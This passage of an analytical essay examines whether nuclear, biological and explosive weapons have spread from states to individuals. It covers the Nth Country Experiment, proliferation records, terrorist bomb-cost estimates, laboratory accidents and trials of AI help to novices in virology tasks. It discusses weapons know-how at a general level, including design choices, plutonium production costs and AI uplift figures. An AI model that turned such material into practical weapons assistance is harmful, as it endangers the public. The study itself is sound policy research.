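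The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their task was to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" explosive force, meaning that a few such weapons would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified help, including computer calculations. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrow might reveal that they were on the right track.

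Most of the information the physicists needed was in the library. Selden later described looking up plutonium, uranium and high explosives in the catalogue and following one publication to the next, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). Governments had published extensively on reactors to promote civilian nuclear power, and a large literature on explosives and shock waves had appeared since 1945. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known. General Leslie Groves, who ran that project, testified in 1945 that this was the "big secret" and that the explosion itself had revealed it, according to Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003).

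The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. They thought they could have finished a uranium gun-type bomb, like the one dropped on Hiroshima, much sooner. But implosion offered a poor country more room for later development, and they also found it a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, noted that a government in a hurry might give less weight to what interested physicists.

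The three physicists, working from a library, completed their report in December 1966 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The design was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. An appendix estimated what a country would need to build five to ten such weapons a year. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, it would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process the uranium and plutonium, which would cost about 60 million dollars. Running them would take several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium, at about 10 million dollars a year. These figures would be roughly ten times as high in today's money. Producing the plutonium would be by far the largest expense, much larger than designing the weapon.

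The experiment's reputation overstates how certain it is that the design would have worked. The National Security Archive presents the experiment as a success, and the documents give this some support. A 1967 State Department notice called the resulting design "workable", and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told audiences that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson remembered Frank telling him that the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

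Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, was unconvinced in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He pointed to the critique by Eby and Germain, whose calculations, made with computer codes the young physicists did not have, did not match the design's predictions. They also thought confidence in the expected force was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most. He said nobody outside the laboratory had evidence that the design worked, though he did not call it a failure.

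Frank's statement and the State Department notice are some evidence against this doubt, but Frank had helped to run the experiment, and the notice only described a briefing by the experiment's organisers. Frank also conceded that not just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory had picked from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment does show that open sources took capable people a long way towards a design by 1967, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have built the weapon. As Wellerstein notes, that would have meant making the plutonium, casting the explosives and assembling the device without killing themselves.

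### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, a prospect he called the "greatest possible danger and hazard". By the end of the 1970s about seven countries had them, including Israel and India. Nine have them today, still well below Kennedy's lower figure.

Kennedy's reasoning was sensible at the time. The knowledge was spreading, more countries were becoming rich enough to pay for a programme, and four had already built the bomb in 18 years. His forecast turned out wrong partly because his fear was widespread and governments acted on it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and committed its other members to do without the bomb and accept inspections. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament.

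### Why the bomb stayed with states

The main obstacle is still fissile material, as the National Security Archive notes. Individuals cannot buy plutonium or highly enriched uranium on any legal market, and producing them has so far required large plants, steady supplies of uranium and many workers. Such plants are also hard to hide, which gives other governments time to object, impose sanctions or bomb them.

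A shortage of practical skill slows even those who have the plans. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and personal contact, unlike explicit knowledge, which can be passed on in a document or computer file. The founders of the Los Alamos laboratory underestimated how much tacit knowledge the work would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

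Later programmes had much of the explicit knowledge and still struggled. Dennis, a historian of science, collects several cases in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, yet it took four years to build its own nuclear industry and copy the American bomb. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme. Livermore, founded in 1952 with full access to the secrets of Los Alamos, failed in its first two tests, and one of the explosions was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device.

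Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. All these countries eventually succeeded, as did Livermore. He also observes that skills can stop being scarce when manufacturers build them into equipment. The need for tacit knowledge can therefore become less of a barrier over time.

Nuclear weapons can also become harder to build if expertise is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if weapons design stopped and the experienced designers died without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense have been uninvented, and making it again would partly require reinventing it. According to Dennis, it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. By contrast,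 Ovadya and Whittlestone described synthetic media as a technology for which wider access generally cannot be undone.

*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) compared every dedicated nuclear weapons project, meaning one that followed a clear decision by top leaders to build a bomb. It found a pattern that is hard to reconcile with the idea that bombs get easier to make.

| | Launched before 1970 | Launched since 1970 |
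|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded | 7 | 3 |
| Failed | 0 | 6 |
| Undecided in 2012 | 0 | 1 (Iran) |
| Average time to a bomb, where successful | About 7 years | About 17 years |

The later projects could draw on decades of published science and a black market in equipment, so they should have been quicker if technical difficulty had been the main obstacle. Hymans attributes the slowdown mostly to bad management. The early projects, even Stalin's, gave scientists considerable control over their own work. Many later ones were run by governments whose leaders could overrule or jail engineers at will.

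In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The engineer thought two years but said one, because he was afraid of Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first run. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over ten years and made no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought equipment from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who also supplied Iran and North Korea, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Khan's network is the closest case in nuclear history to private diffusion, but its known customers were all governments.

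Money does not explain why some states succeeded and others failed. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans calculated that the states that succeeded had an average income of $3,773 a head when they began, compared with $5,520 for those that failed (both in 1990 prices). China succeeded in nine years despite famine and political turmoil. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his scientists from Mao's campaigns.

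Hymans credits the treaty with only part of the slowdown, because its inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s, some 20 years after the slowdown began. But the treaty may have worked mainly by persuading well-organised countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden not to start. If so, the projects launched after 1970 came disproportionately from badly organised governments, and the success rate would have fallen even though building a bomb had become no harder for a competent state. Ten projects are also too few to separate the effects of management from those of sanctions, sabotage and secrecy. Iran, whose project Hymans dates to the mid-1980s, was not among SIPRI's nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026, but foreign attacks and Iran's own political decisions may explain this as well as poor management does.

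Many states also never wanted the bomb. Hymans argues that it is useless for most military purposes and that a government seeking one looks paranoid to its neighbours. Some countries that could have built one relied on American protection instead. The number of nuclear states is low partly because these countries chose not to build bombs, and they could reverse that choice if their alliances changed. SIPRI reports that in 2025 Germany was among the European governments seeking nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain, though these would not give them bombs of their own.

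### What laser enrichment could change

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but weapons generally use uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Most enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by their slight difference in weight. Each centrifuge achieves very little separation, so a plant needs thousands of them. Laser enrichment instead uses light tuned to affect only atoms or molecules containing uranium-235, which can be collected separately. In principle, each pass could separate the isotopes much more fully, so a plant could be smaller and use less electricity.

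This would weaken the barrier that has mattered most. Treaties depend on inspectors and intelligence agencies finding enrichment plants in time, and a small plant is easier to hide. It would also make it easier to build a gun-type bomb, the simplest design, because the main obstacle at present is the scarcity of enriched uranium. The Livermore physicists thought they could have designed a gun-type bomb much sooner than the bomb they did design.

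The record so far suggests that laser enrichment could change which states can build a bomb more than it could enable individuals to build one. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had used lasers, without inspectors' knowledge, to enrich about a fifth of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. This was far too little for a weapon, and it took expert staff at a state research institute to produce it. Commercial progress has also been slow. An American company obtained a licence for a laser enrichment plant in North Carolina in 2012 but never built it. The lasers also demand a good deal of tacit knowledge. Even a successful plant would require far more than Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes", which needed only glass, metal and an electric current.

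### Could terrorists build one?

Selden came to think that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Ted Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that an explosion of less than a kiloton in the right place would be enough for terrorists, who would not need the reliable, powerful weapon that a state wants. In 2006 the physicist Peter Zimmerman and the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis estimated that a terrorist bomb project would cost about $5.4 million, including staff, equipment, uranium and a remote ranch. That is a tiny fraction of the amount budgeted in the Nth Country appendix for plutonium facilities alone.

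Hymans draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that if governments with billions of dollars and whole research institutes so often fail, claims that a stateless group could easily succeed deserve great scepticism. The political scientist John Mueller adds that terrorists have shown less interest in nuclear weapons than people assume. Al-Qaeda reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. Its later leader Ayman al-Zawahiri called the project "wasted time and effort".

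Much of this disagreement depends on where the uranium comes from. Zimmerman and Lewis suppose that the group can buy it. Iraq failed largely because it could not make it, so its failure is weak evidence about a group that has stolen enough material from a state. Such a group would still need skilled people and time to work unnoticed, and its plans could easily go wrong, but the cost of a nuclear industry would no longer prevent it from building a bomb. The risk of nuclear terrorism therefore depends heavily on how well a few dozen governments guard their stocks, and much less on how many people understand the physics.

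### How the official ranking of threats reversed

In April 2010 the Obama administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, which set out American nuclear policy. It was the first such review to rank nuclear terrorism and proliferation as the top threats (Collina 2010, *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*). President Obama said a nuclear exchange between nations was no longer the greatest threat. Two days later he signed New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

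Later reviews changed this ranking. The first Trump administration's 2018 review focused mainly on Russia and China, although it still treated nuclear terrorism as a serious threat. The Biden administration's 2022 review warned that by the 2030s the United States would, for the first time, face two major nuclear powers as rivals.

The reviews fit the swing in emphasis that Deudney described, but neither the reviews nor that swing shows that the capability had spread to small groups. Official rankings partly reflect what a government thinks it can do something about, and securing fissile material was a practical aim in 2010, when Russia was still willing to cooperate. These rankings are a poor measure of where most of the expected harm lies, since the United States and Russia kept thousands of warheads throughout.

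### Arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that no treaty limited the two largest arsenals for the first time in decades. They also mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Russia had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a successor had not begun by the end of September.

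On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and China is adding to them faster than any other country.

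The wider treaty system is under strain too. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. The end of New START also stopped the official declarations of how many strategic weapons the United States and Russia had deployed, so both countries and outside observers must now rely more on estimates. This matters because, in the kind of rivalry Schelling described, fear of the other side's intentions can itself bring on an attack. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

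Nuclear weapons have therefore spread far, but only among states. In 1945 only the richest country in the world could build one, and the least-resourced actor able to do so now is North Korea, one of the poorest. Knowledge spread much further than the ability to make a bomb. By 1967, three newcomers could find most of the information they needed in a library. After eighty years, the main danger is still rivalry between states, and the most serious accidents and near-accidents happened as part of that rivalry. If a private group gets a bomb, it will most likely have to take the material, or the weapon itself, from a government.

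## Have biological weapons followed the path from states to individuals?

A biological weapon uses germs, or poisons made by living things, to harm people, animals or crops. Making one requires nothing like a uranium enrichment plant, because germs multiply by themselves and thousands of laboratories keep them for medical research. If scarce material were all that kept dangerous technologies in the hands of states, biological weapons should have reached individuals long ago.

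### State programmes and the 1972 ban

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1943 at Camp Detrick, an army base in Maryland, because officials feared that Germany and Japan were ahead. Japan's army did attack Chinese towns with plague and other diseases. By the 1960s the American programme had a production plant in Arkansas and had tested its weapons over the Pacific.

President Richard Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and ordered the stocks destroyed. Nuclear weapons already gave the country a stronger deterrent. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also urged the government not to pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. He argued that the United States, as the richest state, had the most to lose if the weapon spread and would be safer if nobody had it.

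The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale only from defectors.

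The US State Department (2025) covered China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in the biological section of its annual report on treaty compliance. In its firmest published finding, it assessed that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department also concluded that China's military continued research with possible weapons uses in 2024, partly using AI, according to The Washington Times (2025).

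These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and in 2002 American intelligence wrongly reported that Iraq had biological weapons. Without inspectors, an accused country can't easily clear itself, because research on vaccines and defences uses much of the same equipment as research on weapons. Each government therefore has some reason to fear that others are cheating and to keep the ability to make such weapons itself. This is a structural risk, which the ban has reduced but not removed.

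### Accidents in laboratories

Laboratory workers were catching the diseases they studied before any state had a modern biological weapons programme. A survey published in 1976 counted 4,079 such infections and at least 173 deaths, according to *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections*. In biology, then, accidents were already happening before the period of state rivalry ended. State programmes also had accidents, such as the 1979 leak from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people.

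From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of the germs and toxins that the government controls most tightly, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven reports involved an infected worker, and none of these workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had permission to handle these agents in 2010, which gives roughly one infection a year for every 6,800 workers.

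According to the same source, the United States had 1,362 laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2008. If all eleven infections had happened there, the rate would have been about one infection a year for every 870 laboratories. This is close to the invented figure of 1 in 1,000 in the earlier worked example, but the typical laboratory accident harmed one person.

Canada requires laboratories to report incidents involving human pathogens and toxins. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361, or about 52 a year, involved a confirmed exposure. Few exposures lead to illness. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that did, six of which involved the common gut bacteria *Salmonella*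 and *E. coli*. Most of the people infected were highly educated and had years of experience.

Worldwide counts are much less complete. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a review that found 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Errors in following procedures accounted for 69.3 per cent. The review almost certainly missed most incidents, because its total averages about 14 a year for the whole world, while the nine Canadian cases alone amount to 1.5 a year. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that every such list is incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies depend on people reporting their own accidents. Even a death may not be clearly recorded. Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes conflicting official accounts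 of how an employee of a Russian plague institute died.

Laboratory accidents can become less frequent even as the number of laboratories grows. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures* reports that the yearly number of laboratory infections has gradually fallen since 1965, although biological research has expanded enormously. If that is right, better equipment and training reduced the chance of an accident at each laboratory faster than the number of laboratories grew. However, the surveys behind this trend did not record how many people were at risk, and they may have missed a larger share of cases in some periods than in others.

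The average accident is also a poor guide to the worst one. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories at least six times, four of them from one laboratory in China. In 2005 a supplier mistakenly put an influenza virus that had stopped circulating in 1968 into test kits, which went to laboratories in 18 countries. This one error exposed all the laboratories at once, so their risks were not independent. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* notes that people born after 1968 were unlikely to be immune. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

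### The influenza strain of 1977

One research accident may already have caused a pandemic. In May 1977, H1N1 influenza, which had disappeared from people in 1957, reappeared in north-east China. It soon reached the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 20 and had never been exposed to the virus. Their illness was usually mild, but older people died too, and estimates of the number of deaths vary widely.

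The evidence for human involvement is genetic. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, yet the 1977 strain was almost identical to samples from about 1950. According to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, the strain had therefore been in storage, and small differences between samples suggest that it got out about a year before anyone noticed. The place of release is therefore uncertain, even though China found the first cases.

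Researchers disagree more about how the virus got out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats it as an accidental release and notes that many samples had a trait typical of the weakened viruses used in live vaccines. This points towards vaccine research, but not all the samples had the trait. A World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had warned that live H1N1 vaccines might spread, after reports that several investigators planned to make them. The timing suggests that such work may have been the source, though the warning concerned a different H1N1 strain. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* stresses that nobody has confirmed any of these explanations.

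There is strong evidence that the virus had been stored, but only weak evidence linking it to any particular laboratory or trial. This uncertainty matters little for classifying the risk, because a laboratory infection and a vaccine trial would both count as accident risk. If a worker caught the virus in a laboratory, it was an ordinary accident. If doctors gave people a live vaccine that then spread, they acted deliberately but did not intend the epidemic, much like the people who released rabbits in Australia. Neither required the technology to have spread to individuals.

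### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

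If the FBI was right, the attack was plainly misuse, because removing one man's motive or access would have prevented it. It is much weaker evidence that biological weapons had spread to individuals. Ivins had the germs, the equipment and decades of experience because a state employed him at Fort Detrick, where the offensive programme had begun in 1943. The least-resourced actor known to have this capability was still a specialist in a state laboratory.

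The attack fits Bostrom's worry about a malicious employee better than the last stage of the three-stage claim. It also shows how misuse can increase other risks. After 2001 the American government greatly expanded research on defences against biological attack, which gave more people access to dangerous germs. Any of these people might cause an accident, and a very few might become attackers.

Groups without a state's help have done less damage. In 1984 followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food in Oregon, but nobody died. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but made no one seriously ill.

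### The bet on "bioterror or bioerror"

In 2017 Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid-19 began before the deadline and exceeded the casualty threshold. But about 18 months into the pandemic, UnHerd noted that the deadline had passed and nobody had settled the bet. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, Rees (2021) considered whether it was time to name a winner.

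Under the wording of the bet, Rees would win whether the cause was an attack or an accident, so the remaining question was whether people had caused the pandemic at all. Some scientists and intelligence agencies think the virus came from an animal, and others think it came from a laboratory in Wuhan. China has not released all the early records that investigators have asked for.

The origin of the virus would change the comparison between stages. If it escaped from a laboratory, accidents have killed far more people than all known biological attacks combined. If it came from an animal, the pandemic belongs in none of the three stages. Rivalry between states also makes the origin harder to establish. According to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Rees thought that identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. A government may therefore prefer one classification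 for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Could thousands of people start a pandemic?

The biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks individuals will soon be able to do much more harm. Esvelt (2021) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that, as far as anyone knew, nobody yet had access to a weapon that could credibly start a pandemic, but that he expected thousands of people to gain access in the near future. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have the information to cause a pandemic single-handedly.

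Esvelt argues that what attackers still mainly lack is the knowledge of which virus would cause a new pandemic. They would also have to obtain the virus, but commercial DNA synthesis has made that easier, and benchtop synthesis machines could make it easier still. If well-meaning researchers identified such a virus, perhaps through gain-of-function experiments, which give a germ new abilities, publishing their findings could give thousands more people the ability to cause a pandemic. Esvelt told the committee that successfully predicting pandemic viruses would increase proliferation at least a hundredfold.

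Nuclear weapons could not spread this way, because publishing a bomb design does not give anyone plutonium. But Esvelt's numbers depend on the assumption that people with the relevant skills could make a biological weapon. Sotos made a similar assumption when he counted people who had written genetics papers. Several scholars who have studied how biological weapons programmes worked think this assumption is mistaken.

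Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compared the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including Aum Shinrikyo's. She found that money, published science and even good scientists were not enough. Much of the necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together for years, and secrecy and bad management kept people from sharing it. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), examined experiments that others had cited as proof that making viruses was becoming easy, and found that they relied on craft skills that the published papers did not convey. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), by Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, rejected as myths the claims that biology had become easy to engineer and that amateurs could readily do what professional laboratories do.

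Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Using a pipette or keeping samples sterile takes days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which tries to prevent engineered pandemics. They argue that the simplest route to serious harm requires only basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, add the example of a Norwegian terrorist who taught himself the chemistry he needed to make a bomb.

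Neither example settles the matter. People with biology degrees usually learned from teachers and colleagues, and a secret attacker would have to do without that help. Making explosives differs from working with viruses, where a worker often cannot see what has gone wrong. But the history of state programmes may overstate the difficulty. Those programmes mostly wanted weapons they could produce in bulk, store and deliver reliably. A person who wanted only to start an outbreak of a contagious disease would not need all of that.

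The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Both sides accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. It is still unclear whether an attacker needs it, and no responsible experiment can test that directly.

### Trials of AI help for novices

Since about 2023 this dispute has focused on AI. If tacit knowledge is the bottleneck, a chatbot that can answer questions at every step might supply some of it. Several AI companies now set safety thresholds by how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This help, called uplift, is measured against what the person could do with other available resources, so measuring it requires a comparison group.

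*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest hands-on trial so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models then available, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. Nobody was allowed to coach them, and staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

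| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | P = 0.76 |
| Finished the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.06 |
| Estimated success on a typical task | 1.42 times the internet-only rate | Baseline | 95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62 times |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. Hong and colleagues calculated the estimate in the last row using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which they fitted after seeing the results. Its interval runs from a moderate disadvantage for the AI group to more than double the success rate. The AI group did get further through the procedures, however. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

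The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but hardly anyone did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial also left out some real obstacles, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project.

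These results give some support to both sides of the tacit knowledge dispute. Fewer than 7 per cent of either group finished the core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests the work is hard for beginners. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to move correctly.

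*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found that bad advice had held some participants back. It reanalysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task that combined planning at a computer with work at the bench. The original study had recorded 56 of 60 participants as requesting the right materials, but the reanalysis found that only 29 used both the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent instead of 21. The paper also reports that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

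This weakens the claim that poor hands-on skill was the only problem, but it does not show that such skill was unimportant, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who planned well may also have been more able, so better advice might help the others less than their 41 per cent success rate suggests. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models, so its result is best read as a measurement of AI in mid-2025.

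AI makes a much clearer difference to work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a 2026 trial in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a critique on a personal blog, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The effect is real, but the ratio shouldn't be read as a measure of competence.

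The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar gain for planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also said that its internal studies had found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This contrasts with the Active Site trial, though the studies may differ in their models, tasks or training. A success rate without a comparison group would not show how much of the novices' success was due to AI.

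Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and that it handled only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. AutoDNA is an early case of what Dennis described for nuclear weapons, where skill stops being scarce once manufacturers build it into equipment. For now, the laboratory's staff need the skill instead of the user, and they could refuse a suspicious request.

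### Who can do what in 2026

How far biological weapons have spread depends on the kind of attack. Since at least 1984, small groups have been able to make hundreds of people ill. Killing people with prepared anthrax has so far required a state programme or, if the FBI was right, a scientist inside one. Nobody is known to have the means to start a pandemic on purpose, and Esvelt's figure of tens of thousands of people able to do so is still a forecast.

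The spread from states to laboratories is much better documented. Several thousand laboratories now work with dangerous germs, and they have regular accidents, nearly all small. The possible exceptions are the 1977 pandemic and Covid-19. Because their causes are uncertain, nobody can say with confidence how much harm accidents have done. But civilian research developed alongside weapons programmes rather than out of them, and both had accidents.

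State rivalry also persists, and AI could strengthen it. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain relatively less from AI than beginners, because states start with more skill. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists and advanced laboratories. An insider like the one the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would already have the access and practical experience that most novices in the trials lacked.

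## Which destructive technologies have reached individuals, and why?

Explosives, hacking tools and small drones have all reached private individuals, but by different routes. Dynamite was a commercial product from the start. The hacking tool EternalBlue was an American state secret until someone leaked it, and hobby shops sold small drones. Comparing these technologies with nuclear and biological weapons may show what lets a technology spread to individuals, and whether only fairly weak ones spread that far.

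### Dynamite

The Swedish inventor Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer way to blast rock. Its active ingredient, nitroglycerine, is a liquid much stronger than gunpowder, but a jolt can make it explode. Lundström writes in *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies* that the first American factory to make nitroglycerine lasted three years before explosions destroyed it. Nobel soaked the liquid into an absorbent powder to make a solid that people could carry more safely, and used a small separate charge to set it off. This reduced the risk of accidents, but it also made misuse easier, because bombers could carry dynamite more safely too.

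Nobel could not control who made dynamite. Within ten years he had a share in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries, built with less than £50,000 of capital in total. For most of the 1870s he had no patent protection for dynamite in Germany, where eight other companies eventually competed with his. Prices in Britain fell as German manufacturers moved in. Cronin counted as many as 125 varieties of dynamite, according to a review of her *Power to the People* in *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). Governments hesitated to restrict a product that mines and railways relied on. In Oregon anyone could buy it for 36 cents a pound, as Cronin (2020) notes in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*.

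Irish republicans in the United States, known as Fenians, were among the first to use dynamite for a sustained bombing campaign. Kenna's *One skilled scientist is worth an army* describes a "dynamite school" in Brooklyn, where an Irishman posing as a Russian expert called Professor Mezzeroff taught recruits to make explosives from ordinary trade materials. At least four of his students went on to work in Britain and Ireland. The campaign lasted from 1881 to 1885 and peaked on 24 January 1885, when bombs exploded almost simultaneously at the Tower of London and in Parliament. By the end of the campaign, twenty men were under arrest.

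In *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914*, Jensen (2015) counts more than 220 people killed and 750 injured in real or alleged anarchist attacks outside Russia, or about six deaths a year over that period. Including Russia, where such violence soared after the 1905 revolution, the death toll may exceed 1,000. One bomb at Barcelona's opera house in 1893 killed 20 people and seriously injured 50 more, according to the magazine Overland. Another 80 explosions hit the city between 1903 and 1909. In 1920, a cartload of dynamite killed 38 people on Wall Street.

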